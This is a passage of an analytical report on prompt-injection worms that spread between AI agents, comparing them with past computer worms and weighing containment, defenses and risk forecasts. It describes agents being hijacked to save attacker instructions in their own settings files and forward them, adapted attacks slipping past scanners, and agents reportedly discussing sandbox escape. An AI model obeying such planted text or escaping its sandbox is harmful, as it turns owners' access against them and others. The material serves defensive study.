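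The people fighting Conficker had some success in keeping its author from using the botnet, but failed to clean it up. Infected machines checked 250 domain names a day for new instructions, and the Conficker Working Group registered or blocked those names first. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day, which left the group less than three weeks to organise blocking in over 100 countries. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) calls the blocking very successful, although nearly a million machines still fetched the new version. That judgement comes mainly from interviews with the group's members, who also said that cleaning the machines had been their biggest failure. *Post-mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders took over the domains, though the attackers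 had long since abandoned the botnet.

The software industry took nearly a decade to make drive-by downloads uncommon, counting from Google's survey of malicious pages in 2007. According to Microsoft (2016), malicious Java programs made up almost half of one category of web attacks in some quarters of 2014, and had almost vanished by the end of 2015, after changes to Java and Internet Explorer. Attackers moved to Flash, another browser plug-in. Proofpoint's *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?* reports that exploit kit activity then fell by 94% between January and May 2016. Unit 42 points out that the kits barely worked against Chrome, which updated itself often, and that people were leaving the browsers the kits could attack. The fall was so sudden that the shutdown of two leading kits, Nuclear and Angler, that year probably contributed too. Adobe retired Flash at the end of 2020.

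### How fast containment has to be

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues worked out how little time defenders would have to stop a worm like Code Red. They set patching aside as too slow, since it had taken 16 days for most of the machines infected in 2001 to get the fix, and simulated two ways of cutting the worm off from 360,000 vulnerable machines. A defense succeeded if, in at least 95% of runs, no more than 1% of the machines were infected after 24 hours.

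The first method was to block all traffic from each machine known to be infected. It worked only if every defender learned of a new infection within 20 minutes. An infected machine took about that long on average to find its next victim, so with a slower response the reproduction number rose above one. The second method was to recognise the worm's content and block it wherever it came from. This gave defenders two hours to respond, because a single alert could stop every copy.

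Defenders had much less time to stop faster worms. To hold infections to 10% against a worm ten times as aggressive as Code Red, they had to respond within 3 minutes using the first method and 18 minutes using the second. At a hundred times Code Red's rate, which Slammer exceeded, they had about two minutes using content filters.

The same reasoning gives rough deadlines for agents. Suppose infections spread as *AgentWorm* projects, and an agent's five contacts take a day. Each infected agent would then cause two to four infections a day, so suspending agents one by one would work only if each suspension came within about 6 to 12 hours. Defenders would have four to six days to deploy a filter that recognised the worm's text before 1% of 40,000 agents were infected, or seven to eleven days for a product with 10 million users. If the five contacts took an hour, suspensions would have to come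 within 15 to 30 minutes, and the filter would have to be in place within 4 to 11 hours. All these times start from the first infection, when there is almost nothing to notice, and defenders would have less time if the outbreak happened to spread faster at first.

Content filtering is also harder against a prompt worm, because a model may reword the text before passing it on. Moore and colleagues note that if every copy of a worm is different, each needs its own signature, and filtering works no better than blocking machines one by one. A filter that judges meaning could still recognise many versions. Anthropic's filters, for example, cut the success rate of the strongest coding attack on Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. A reduction of that size would slow a worm considerably but might not stop it.

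Partial cooperation helped only if the right companies took part. With a two-hour response, filters at three quarters of customer networks still let the simulated Code Red infect more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines, while filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5%. The big model providers may be similarly well placed today, because a few companies process text for a large share of agents. But when the worm was ten times faster, even the top 100 internet providers could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. Their filters covered about 99% of the routes between machines, and the worm spread through the rest. A prompt worm could also keep spreading through agents that no large provider controls.

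### Who could act today

A model provider could suspend the accounts of infected agents or block the worm's text for all its customers, because it processes everything its models read and write. This includes traffic from self-hosted agents that call its models over the internet. Once staff had recognised the worm, either step would probably take minutes or hours, but nobody has measured this because no provider is known to have faced a prompt worm outside its own tests. Recognising the worm could take much longer, as it did at MySpace.

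A blunter option is for the maker of a consumer agent to stop every user's agent from sending messages without approval. This would halt the spread even before anyone understood how the worm's text worked. But a prompt worm travels through email and chat, so unlike Slammer, it can't be blocked without disrupting legitimate messages. The company would have to make its product much less useful for millions of people, perhaps because of a few hundred suspicious messages, and it might well wait for more evidence. Training a model to resist the attack would cause less disruption but take far longer.

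The developers of an open-source agent can write an update quickly, but they then have to wait for owners to install it. In one early scan, nearly half of the open OpenClaw control panels were running versions with serious flaws.

Registries and marketplaces can withdraw a malicious package or skill, which protects everyone who has not yet installed it. Withdrawal would also break a chain of infections in which each agent recommends the same skill to the next, but it does not repair agents that have already copied the attacker's instructions into their own files. OpenClaw's marketplace automatically scans new skills for malware but doesn't require anyone to review them. Scans that look for known patterns are easy to evade. In the *AgentWorm* trials, Hermes Agent's scanner blocked the original attacks every time but let all three adapted versions through without a warning.

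| Means | Who controls it | Speed | Effect on a self-hosted agent with its own open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending accounts, filtering text | Model provider | Probably minutes to hours after recognition | None |
| Switching off an ability for all users | Maker of a consumer agent | Probably minutes to hours after recognition | None |
| Software update | Developers of the agent program | Days to months, depending on owners | Works once installed |
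| Removing packages, cancelling credentials | Registry | Under two hours to three days in August 2026 | Prevents new infections from that source |
| Removing skills | Marketplace | No published measurements | Prevents new infections from that source |
| Limiting permissions | Owner | Immediate, if the owner acts | Works |

### Response times in the package worms

The package worms provide the best recent measurements. During ChainDrop, the first public warning came within 45 minutes, and the malicious version of keyv remained the current version for about 100 minutes. This response was much faster than the response to Code Red. But the worm had already spread using stolen credentials, and it kept infecting packages for about two more hours.

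Defenders were slower to remove less prominent packages. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) found two infected packages that stayed available for 72 hours. Five days after the outbreak began, five GitHub repositories were still spreading the malware through settings files for coding agents, and hijacked accounts were still creating new infected repositories. More than 3,800 public repositories containing credentials stolen in this and other recent waves were also still online, where any other attacker could find them. OX sells security software and harshly criticizes GitHub, but others could have checked these observations at the time.

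GitHub announced automatic malware scanning of new npm packages on 28 July, a week before the outbreak, but the scanner failed to stop a worm from a known family. OX suspects that the attackers had tested their code against the scanner, though the outbreak doesn't prove this. Scanning packages could not have helped in another case OX describes, where an entry in the official registry of tools for AI agents pointed to a clean package and the malware was in the linked GitHub repository.

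Cancelling stolen credentials is the most direct way to stop a package worm, but attackers have planned for it. The May 2026 version of Mini Shai-Hulud deleted files when defenders cancelled the credentials it had stolen, so they had to disconnect the infected machine first.

Changing how a registry works takes much longer than removing packages from it. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that GitHub took almost four months to fix a flaw in npm's publishing system that had left more than 1,500 packages open to attack. Bloom Security, which found the flaw, estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer at a large company. If that is right, a malicious package does not have to be online long before some agent installs it, often with nobody watching.

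Defenders now respond within an hour or two when an attack hits a popular package that many companies watch, but they took days to respond in less closely watched parts of the same outbreak. The response to a prompt worm would probably take closer to days than hours, because outsiders can't see most of what agents send each other.

### Agents that no company controls

If an owner runs OpenClaw at home with an open-weight model on the same machine, no provider can suspend the agent or filter its model's input. The agent gets a new version of the model only if the owner downloads it. The worm could spread between many such agents without any AI company seeing its text.

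Some outsiders could still help. Such agents usually communicate through somebody else's email or chat service, which could block the worm's messages as it blocks spam. If the worm depends on a web page or a marketplace skill, the host can remove that page or skill. The worm in *Share-Borne AI Virus* relied on an online service run by the attacker, and taking that service down would have had much the same effect as Hutchins's domain had on WannaCry. None of this would clean the agents already infected. After Conficker, owners were left to clean their own machines, and many never did.

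Many self-hosted agents still depend on an outside company, because their owners rent access to a model. Companies that host open-weight models for others could filter text in the same way as the large developers, although owners could then switch to a host that doesn't filter.

### The AgentWorm defense tests

Most of the protection for agents like these has to be in place before an outbreak. *AgentWorm* tested defenses available to owners in OpenClaw's existing settings, using four of the paper's five language models. The first defense was a set of rules in the agent's files, taken from advice that circulates among OpenClaw users. The researchers tested three levels of rules, each adding to the one before, with 180 trials per level.

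| Written rules | Web page | Marketplace extension | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Also: treat outside content as data | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Also: never change own settings files on request | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

The second level did little better than the first. It appeared to do worse for marketplace extensions, which *AgentWorm* attributes to how the model interprets text already in its files, but each of those figures comes from only 60 trials, so the difference could easily be chance. The third level helped more, but the attack still succeeded 37% of the time, far more often than an outbreak needs if each agent has five contacts per cycle. The attack also had not been adapted to get around the rules.

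In most of the failures the researchers examined, the model had read the protective rule and the attacker's text in the same file and given them equal weight. It then tended to follow the more specific of the two, which was the attacker's list of steps.

The second defense restricted which commands the agent could run, and the third put its tools in a sandbox.

| Stage of the attack | No restrictions | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
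|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stored the instructions | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent carried out the harmful task | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passed the text on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the harmful task completely but barely affected the spread, because the agent changes its own files and sends messages through functions that the restriction doesn't cover. *AgentWorm* compares an agent in this state to a carrier without symptoms. The owner would see nothing wrong, and the attacker could later send a task that needed no forbidden command.

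The sandbox stopped all three stages because changes to the agent's settings stayed inside a temporary container, which OpenClaw deleted at the end of the session. This is strong evidence that the sandbox stops this worm, regardless of how well the model resists the attack, but weaker evidence about prompt worms in general. The *AgentWorm* attack had to save itself before it could spread, whereas the *Prompt Infection* attack passed between agents without surviving the session. An attacker might also find a flaw that lets code escape the container.

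Owners leave the sandbox off mainly because OpenClaw ships with it off. The documentation gives it less prominence than the command restrictions, so a careful owner may well turn on the wrong protection. The restrictions have also hurt the reputation of security settings. In one bug report, an owner who permanently approved a single harmless command had unknowingly approved every command. In another, a security setting had no effect. A sandbox probably makes an agent less useful, since many people install one so that it can change files on their computer, but *AgentWorm* did not measure how much useful work the agents could still do. Its main recommendation is to turn the sandbox on by default and make owners switch it off deliberately.

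### Designing agents that resist

The defenses so far either rely on the model to behave safely or limit the damage when it doesn't. Another approach is to build the agent so that outside text can't determine its actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, called CaMeL. One model receives only the owner's request and writes a plan for it as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails or web pages and extracts the information the plan needs. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against security rules before every action.

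With this design, a malicious email can still make a summary wrong, but it can't add a step such as forwarding itself to the owner's contacts. On a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. The tasks it loses are of a kind that people increasingly want agents to do. For example, if the owner says "do whatever this email asks", the plan depends on text that the planning model isn't allowed to see. Somebody also has to write the security rules, and if they're too strict, the owner has to keep approving actions.

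*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposes a defense against worms that save themselves in an agent's files. The paper argues that ordinary access controls don't help, because the worm only does things the agent is allowed to do. The danger arises when the agent saves outside text, a model later reads it back, and the agent then takes a risky action. The proposed defense labels outside text and prevents the model from reading it back as trusted. It also locks settings files, keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory, and reduces the agent's permissions after it has read something from outside.

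The paper includes a proof that no worm can complete the sequence if all these rules hold, and reports that the defense blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated while ordinary work continued. The proof depends on accurate labels, because an agent may trust text that loses its label while passing through another program. Keeping labels intact across dozens of messaging services would be hard.

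A simpler approach is to limit which permissions an agent can combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent working without supervision have at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. This is sensible protection against data theft, but prompt worms can still spread through agents that have no private data. Preventing this would mean barring agents that read untrusted text from sending messages, which would make an email assistant much less useful.

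Limiting how many new contacts an agent can message would be less disruptive. Moore and colleagues discuss an early version that capped how often a computer could connect to machines it had not contacted before. They judged that it could slow a worm up to tenfold without much effect on normal use, though the worm would still grow exponentially. If a similar cap reduced an agent's contacts from five per cycle to one every two cycles, with 5% of infected agents cleaned per cycle, the attack success rate a worm needs to grow would rise from about 1% to about 11%. The laboratory attacks in *AgentWorm* would still spread, but they would take 20 to 46 cycles to infect 1% of 40,000 agents, instead of four to six. The cap would be less effective against a worm that kept to its victims' existing contacts, as ILOVEYOU did.

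## How likely and how costly would a mass outbreak be?

### What an attacker would gain

Botnet operators have mostly earned money by selling the use of captured machines. GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, gives examples in its 2026 report on worms. SoBig, a worm from 2003, used infected computers to send spam, apparently for profit. The criminal group behind the Storm Worm of 2007 charged for flooding the websites of security companies and anti-spam campaigners with traffic.

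A hijacked agent is valuable to an attacker mainly for what its owner has given it access to. The best-documented target is credentials, which both SANDWORM_MODE and ChainDrop sought. Attackers can also sell stolen access to AI models. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to enter its AI services and reselling the access. Agents that can shop, such as OpenAI's Dots, might let an attacker spend the owner's money, but the attacks described in earlier sections went after credentials.

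An attacker can steal all of this without a worm, and has good reasons to avoid one. Conficker spread so widely that it became "too hot to use" for the Ukrainian group that released it. Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide gang after their attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. That was a single targeted attack, and a worm could cause many such incidents at once.

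Worms have also made little money for attackers. WannaCry's ransom accounts received about $250,000, or roughly a dollar per infected machine. GovAI contrasts this with North Korea's targeted thefts, which include $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. The comparison somewhat understates what a worm could earn, because WannaCry's payment system was faulty and a researcher stopped the outbreak on its first day.

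The package worms show that self-spreading code can be used for theft. A worm that copies credentials within seconds of arriving has them before anyone responds, so its author has less reason to avoid detection than someone building a botnet. However, the first Shai-Hulud worm posted its stolen credentials publicly, which is odd if its author wanted exclusive use of them.

NotPetya shows that a state may release a worm for reasons other than profit. The worm also hit Russian companies, and Russia has not released another like it, even during its full-scale war in Ukraine. GovAI suggests that fear of such collateral damage may be one reason.

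The argument about profit also doesn't apply to many of the people who have written worms. Of 17 major worms that GovAI reviewed, only four were clearly released for money, and two more may have been. The programmers who wrote ILOVEYOU and Sasser apparently wanted to prove their skill. Organised criminals may well prefer quiet theft, but someone who wants attention could still release a worm.

### Why large worms became rare

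GovAI studied worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many machines, and asked how much the danger would grow if AI helped more people write the code that breaks in.

The 17 worms come from a dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, which includes only attacks that at least one public source blamed for more than $800 million in damage. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004, and individuals apparently created many of them. Only WannaCry and NotPetya have appeared since 2009, and states launched both. Better email filters and automatic updates explain much of the decline. After Microsoft changed the default update setting in Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date software rose from 5% to 90%.

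GovAI argues that the main obstacle is now the need for an "elite exploit". Such an exploit attacks software used by more than ten million systems, needs no action from the victim, and lets the attacker run code with an administrator's powers or higher. EternalBlue, the leaked American exploit behind WannaCry, was one. Its developers reportedly needed nearly a year to find the flaw and write the code. Within eleven weeks of the leak, two states had used it in worms. No comparable worm has appeared at any other time since 2009.

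This is good evidence that elite exploits matter, but they are not the only obstacle. Anybody could download EternalBlue once it was public, yet no individual hacker is known to have built a worm as damaging as WannaCry before most owners had patched their machines. Within about a month, somebody built EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the leaked tools, but it carried no destructive payload, and its author withdrew it after the press noticed.

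Elite exploits are still scarce, and brokers pay $1 million or more for one. GovAI counted about four used in attacks between 2020 and 2024 and five in 2025 alone, all held by states or spyware companies. It sorted the cases with an AI model and has not had the results checked. The count also leaves out the many exploits that never become public.

### The risk model

GovAI divides attackers into five classes. For each class i, it multiplies the probability that such an attacker could build a data-damaging worm by the probability that at least one member would release it. If the result is pᵢ, then

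expected damage per year = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

The bracketed term is the probability that at least one class attacks. The formula covers only the first major attack of the year, because that attack might inspire imitators or frighten companies into improving their security.

Each cell in the table lists GovAI's own estimate, then the median estimate of the experts it surveyed, then the median estimate of the superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). All the estimates assume no further progress in AI.

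| Type of attacker | Number | At least one willing | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | About 1 million | 99 / 90 / 99% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 1% |
| Professional working alone | 10,000–100,000 | 85 / 85 / 99% | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5% | 8 / 0 / 7% |
| Team of 10 | 100–1,000 | 4 / 60 / 90% | 6 / 1 / 25% | 33 / 5 / 50% |
| State-level team of 100 | 10–50 | 4 / 57 / 18% | 33 / 27 / 70% | 100 / 55 / 95% |
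| State-level team of 1,000 | About 5 | 3 / 35 / 5% | 95 / 94 / 95% | 100 / 98 / 99% |

The people most willing to release a worm are currently the least able to build one. AI that wrote elite exploits would change this mainly by helping professionals who work alone. GovAI estimates that if a quarter of these professionals gained the ability, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

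Multiplying the medians in the table gives a yearly chance of attack of about 4% on GovAI's figures, 38% on the experts' and 26% on the superforecasters'. This is cruder than GovAI's method, which simulated the full range of answers, but it shows how much the estimate depends on guesses about what states and criminal teams want. The expert medians come from only four people.

The model also treats everyone in a class as equally capable. If the percentages were shares of individuals, a quarter of 10,000 to 100,000 professionals could write the exploit, and 8% of those could do the rest. That would leave 200 to 2,000 people able to build the worm, and only one of them would need to release it. GovAI concedes that a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

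### What worms cost

Most published cost estimates for older worms are unreliable. At a 2003 US congressional hearing, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Many of the highest figures from that period came from a consultancy that kept its method secret and benefited from the publicity. The $2.6 billion estimate for Code Red and its successor also deserves some caution.

The evidence for NotPetya is better. A 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues found $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and a $7.3 billion fall in revenue further down their supply chains. Competitors probably picked up some of the lost sales, but the study left out governments and all Ukrainian companies. GovAI got only $2.6 billion worldwide when it worked from a Ukrainian minister's estimate of the national cost. It gives more weight to Crosignani's study and estimates a total of about $10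 billion, or $17,000 per infected machine.

The cost per machine for NotPetya assumes about 670,000 infections, a number based on one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine. If that number is right, NotPetya would have infected more machines than WannaCry, but the estimate is too weak to show this. GovAI estimates, with less confidence, that WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion.

Both worms could have been much worse. GovAI estimates that a worst-case version of WannaCry in 2017 would have caused around $100 billion in damage. Simple extrapolation gives $3.9 trillion if WannaCry had kept doubling every 1.2 hours for another 13 hours. GovAI rejects that figure because spread slows as victims run out, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when further computers fail.

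That estimate relies partly on scenarios published in 2019 by the insurance market Lloyd's. In the mildest, a worm encrypts about 30 million computers at 250,000 companies and costs the world economy $85 billion, of which $50 billion is lost productivity and consumption and only $1 billion is ransom payments. In the most severe, it reaches 613,000 companies, also deletes backups, and costs $193 billion. The worm in these scenarios arrives by email and sends itself to each victim's contacts, so it spreads much as a prompt worm might. GovAI uses $150 billion as a rough upper bound for the cost of a worm today.

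### The pilot survey

GovAI ran its survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The first round, in July and August 2025, had 13 superforecasters and eight experts, though two of the experts answered only a shorter version. The survey figures in the table above come from the second round that winter, which had 13 superforecasters but only four experts. GovAI chose experts who were easy to reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the report.

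Respondents first estimated the damage from data-damaging worms in 2026 assuming no further progress in AI. They then estimated it again assuming that an AI model enabled a quarter of lone professionals to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work, and that anyone could download the model without safeguards.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
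| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, if AI gave attackers this ability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected total damage, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if AI gave attackers this ability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The percentages in the first row follow from the reported increases of 3.5 times for experts and 3 times for superforecasters. The two groups agree fairly closely that the ability would roughly triple the risk, but they agree less about the baseline risk.

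GovAI itself finds the $10 billion and $15 billion baselines implausible, because the combined cost of WannaCry and NotPetya averages around $1 billion a year since 2009. The two worms also imply a 13% yearly chance of a worm that costs at least $1 billion. But both depended on the same leak, and counting them as one event would halve that rate.

The median respondent in each group thought that safeguards on the model, or four months of early access for defenders, would reduce the risk. They disagreed widely about how much.

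### What 2026 has shown so far

By early December 2026, no worm was publicly known to have caused $10 billion in damage that year. This is weak evidence about the forecasts' accuracy, because even if attackers had gained the ability, the median expert would have put the chance of a year without such a worm at 59%, and the median superforecaster at 85%.

The forecasts of AI progress have held up less well. The median expert expected AI to give attackers this ability in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (GovAI's summary and main text differ by a year). In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier model had produced two from the same flaws in several hundred attempts. Mythos also wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the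 first within 31 minutes of the patch.

One Mythos exploit needed no click and gave complete control of the machine, but it did not count as elite because the software it attacked, FreeBSD, was not common enough. Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations. GovAI concluded that the ability it had asked about was not yet widely available, but that an equally strong downloadable model without safeguards might provide it.

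### Applying the estimates to hijacked agents

GovAI's figures don't cover prompt worms. GovAI excluded worms that need some user action, worms that combine several weaker exploits, and worms that adapt after release, like the one Guan and colleagues built. It acknowledges that AI might make some of these possible sooner. Any conclusions about agents therefore have to be inferred from its work.

The capability estimates apply least well to prompt worms. A message that hijacks an agent can do much of what an elite exploit does. It needs no click if the agent reads its owner's mail unprompted, it acts with the owner's permissions, and it might work on a product with ten million users. But it is less reliable and usually lacks an administrator's powers, so it might destroy the owner's files but not the backups. We therefore can't use the near-zero chance that a lone hacker could develop an elite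 exploit to judge whether one could write a prompt worm. The harder task is to find text that hijacks many differently configured agents and still works after they copy it. There is no published estimate of how many people could do that.

The willingness estimates carry over better, because they concern people's motives. If a million hobbyists could easily release a prompt worm, one of them probably would, so the chance of an outbreak would be close to the chance that suitable text exists. If only a few skilled teams could write that text, their restraint would matter much more. States may have one less reason for restraint, since a prompt worm would not use up an exploit that took a year to develop. But text that reliably hijacks a leading model would also be valuable for spying, and a noisy outbreak would waste it.

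If a prompt worm hijacked 360,000 agents, about as many as the computers Code Red infected, the cost per victim would be the hardest figure to estimate from past worms.

| Assumed cost per victim | Total for 360,000 agents | Agents needed for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $17,000, as for NotPetya | $6.1 billion | 590,000 |
| $2,600, as in the more severe Lloyd's scenarios | $0.9 billion | 3.8 million |
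| $100, an illustrative figure for personal agents | $36 million | 100 million |

The first two figures are high because the infected computers stopped whole companies from working. An agent that manages a company's servers could do comparable harm, but one that books restaurants could not. An outbreak with as many victims as Code Red could therefore cost less than one targeted theft, unless many of the agents worked for businesses. Responding to the outbreak could raise the cost further, because companies that rely on agents would lose work if the maker had to switch them off.

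### Other forecasts and expert opinion

In January 2025, Axios' *AI will supercharge cyber weapons within two years, experts warn* reported that Goldilock, a British security startup, expected malware run by AI agents to be a reality in two years. This was broadly right, since several research teams had built such malware by mid-2026. Goldilock also predicted that the malware would adapt to avoid detection, but the worm that Guan and colleagues built was easy to spot.

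Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market site, have bet on whether AI will copy itself. For a "yes", *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* required a chain of three computers, each compromised by AI running on the one before. It resolved to "no". In *AI Warning Signs*, traders in January 2025 gave an 82% chance that an AI system would copy itself onto at least 50 devices before 2030. Fifty devices would be far fewer than in a mass outbreak, and a prompt worm might not count because it copies instructions, not the model.

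Broader surveys group worms with many other dangers, so they provide little evidence about worms specifically. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes one in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to prevent it, where a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The worst-case version of WannaCry would only just reach that threshold. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters consider a major AI-driven harm more likely than not by 2050.

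The security writer Daniel Miessler argues in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that the first big AI hack could be a worm of this kind. Miessler says attackers are already collecting email addresses, web forms and chat accounts that might feed text to an agent, and are waiting until enough people have connected one. Miessler expects such an attack to become very likely in late 2026 or early 2027, as freely available models catch up with GPT-6 or Fable 5. Waiting would make sense for an attacker who expected only one good opportunity, and it would explain why no such outbreak has happened yet. But the lack of an outbreak would be just as likely if prompt worms were too unreliable to be worth releasing.

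Johansmeyer is more sceptical about cyber catastrophes in general. His dataset uses the highest published figure for each attack, partly to show that even with those figures the risk is lower than many people claim. GovAI considers a hypothetical worm that spreads through iPhone messages, and says security systems would probably detect and stop the bulk messages. A prompt worm that wrote to everyone in its victims' address books would have the same problem, although one that added itself to a few ordinary replies might not.

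## Which signs would show the threat arriving?

Code Red, Conficker, Mirai and WannaCry all followed public warnings that such an outbreak was possible, but the warnings gave no date.

| Outbreak | Public warning | Time before the outbreak | Earlier use of the same weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | Microsoft's security bulletin of 18 June | 31 days | A faulty first version of the worm, 7 days before |
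| Conficker, late 2008 | Microsoft's patch | Weeks at most | Targeted attacks, which prompted the patch |
| Mirai, August 2016 | An anonymous researcher's account of a botnet built through default passwords | Over 3 years | The researcher's botnet, about 420,000 devices |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Microsoft's patch, then the leak of the American exploit | 2 months, then 4 weeks | Break-ins with the leaked tools, from about 3 weeks before |

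The release of a patch for a flaw that needs no click is a poor guide to when a worm will appear. Slammer came six months after the patch for the flaw it used, and the BlueKeep flaw of 2019 never led to a large worm. Earlier use of the weakness on a smaller scale, shown in the last column, seems more useful because it happened in all four cases, but it isn't reliable either, since criminals also exploited BlueKeep.

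*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates prompt injection's emergence as a security concern to September 2022, so the public has had more than four years' general warning about agents, longer than it had before Mirai. Another demonstration that agents can be hijacked should therefore hardly change a forecast. An attempt by criminals to spread an attack through written instructions should change it more, even if it fails.

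News about agents also reaches the public late. OpenAI found self-copying text in its models on 27 June 2026 and published the finding 90 days later, according to Cross. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), subtitled "AI Worming through Word", appeared after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft. The researcher had planned to wait 90 days but extended the period twice. The delay gives developers time to fix a problem, but outsiders may be looking at evidence that is three to five months old.

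### How many recorded attacks have spread?

Brodt and colleagues come closest to a public count of attacks that spread. They collected 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded how far each attack got through seven stages. One stage is lateral movement, in which the attack passes from the place it first compromised to another agent, user or application. None of the 3 attacks from 2023 did this, compared with 3 of 12 in 2024 and 8 of 21 in 2025 and January 2026.

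The apparent rise is weak evidence of a trend. If a third of attacks had moved on in both later periods, the expected counts would be 4 and 7, each only one away from the actual counts.

Lateral movement is also a much broader category than worms. In three of the eight recent cases, the attack abused an agent's permissions to reach something else the agent's owner used. One of them turned a calendar invitation into control of smart-home devices through Google Assistant. Only two of the eight copied themselves: AgentHopper, which spread through code repositories, and ZombieAgent, which attacked ChatGPT. Two of the 12 attacks from 2024, Morris II and *Prompt Infection*, also copied themselves. The share of all attacks that copied themselves therefore fell from 17% to 10%, but two cases in each period are too few to show a trend.

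The collection mixes researchers' demonstrations with real attacks and covers well-known cases, so it partly measures what researchers found interesting. A better count for forecasting would include only real attacks in which the text copied itself to another owner's agent, and that count is still zero on the public evidence.

### Agents for sale

On 22 February 2026, a user of the criminal marketplace BreachForums offered access to the computer of a British chief executive for $25,000 in cryptocurrency. *When OpenClaw, Your AI Personal Assistant, Becomes the Backdoor* (Simonovich, 2026) reports that the offer included the executive's OpenClaw agent, with its stored conversations and the keys to a trading account. The seller said the executive was still chatting to the agent.

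Simonovich considers this one of the first cases of a criminal marketing an AI assistant as a way into a company. But the seller had joined that month and had no reputation on the site, so the offer may not have been genuine. Even if it was, it involved only one machine, and the listing doesn't show that anyone had used prompt injection.

Somebody who controlled 100,000 hijacked agents would probably offer them in bulk at a low price, as botnet operators do with computers, because they could not find a buyer for each agent at $25,000.

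Other news from criminal forums is easy to mistake for this. In *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the security company Bitsight measured a 67% jump in talk about AI agents. The article also reports the sale of a hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys. Such keys let a program use a model at the victim's expense, but they don't give the thief control of the victim's agent.

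More seriously, Simonovich's article lists more than 30,000 "actively compromised" OpenClaw agents and credits Bitsight, but Bitsight's count of that size covered agents open to the internet, whether or not anyone had broken into them. A reader who took the label literally would conclude that a large outbreak had already happened.

### Agents that write to each other

A prompt worm needs agents that read each other's messages with nobody checking, but the published figures on these messages come from a few unusual sites. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Moltbook had over 1.5 million registered agents and that more than 100,000 messages appeared there in under a week. If the total was close to 100,000, at least nine in ten of those agents had posted nothing.

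The figures for OpenAI's agents on a German wiki are less consistent. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names the agents chose. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) gives 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months. The weekly rate is between about 1,200 and 3,000. All these agents apparently belonged to one company, so even a much higher rate would be little evidence of contact between different owners' agents. The "hijack" in Townsend's title refers to the trouble the agents caused for the website, and nobody had hijacked the agents themselves.

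### Ten signs to watch

The table marks a sign as early if it could appear before any outbreak, and as late if it can appear only once a worm is spreading. The fifth column is a judgement. Its 1% figure for hijacking is the growth threshold from the earlier example of five contacts per cycle.

| Sign | Stage | Who publishes it | Latest reading | Reading that should change a forecast | Possible false alarm |
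|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of hijacking under repeated attack | Early | AI developers, Gray Swan, government institutes | From 1% within 15 tries to 57% per try, depending on the test | Over 1% per try with filters on, for one text used unchanged on several makers' agents | A stronger test attacker, not a weaker agent |
| Share of recorded attacks that moved on | Early | Brodt and colleagues, once | 8 of 21, of which 2 copied themselves | Several self-copying attacks by criminals in a year | Demonstrations, or movement between one owner's programs |
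| Criminal worms that use written instructions | Early | Security companies | Instructions help with theft or start malware | Instructions do the spreading, even if the worm fails | Code worms that only target AI tools |
| Share of agents with a sandbox | Early | Nobody regularly | 0 of 82 published OpenClaw files | Sandbox on by default, which should lower the forecast | A sample of unusually careful or careless owners |
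| Hijacked agents for sale | Early | Security companies that watch criminal forums | One agent, for $25,000 | Thousands from one seller at a low price | Stolen model keys, or ordinary hacked computers |
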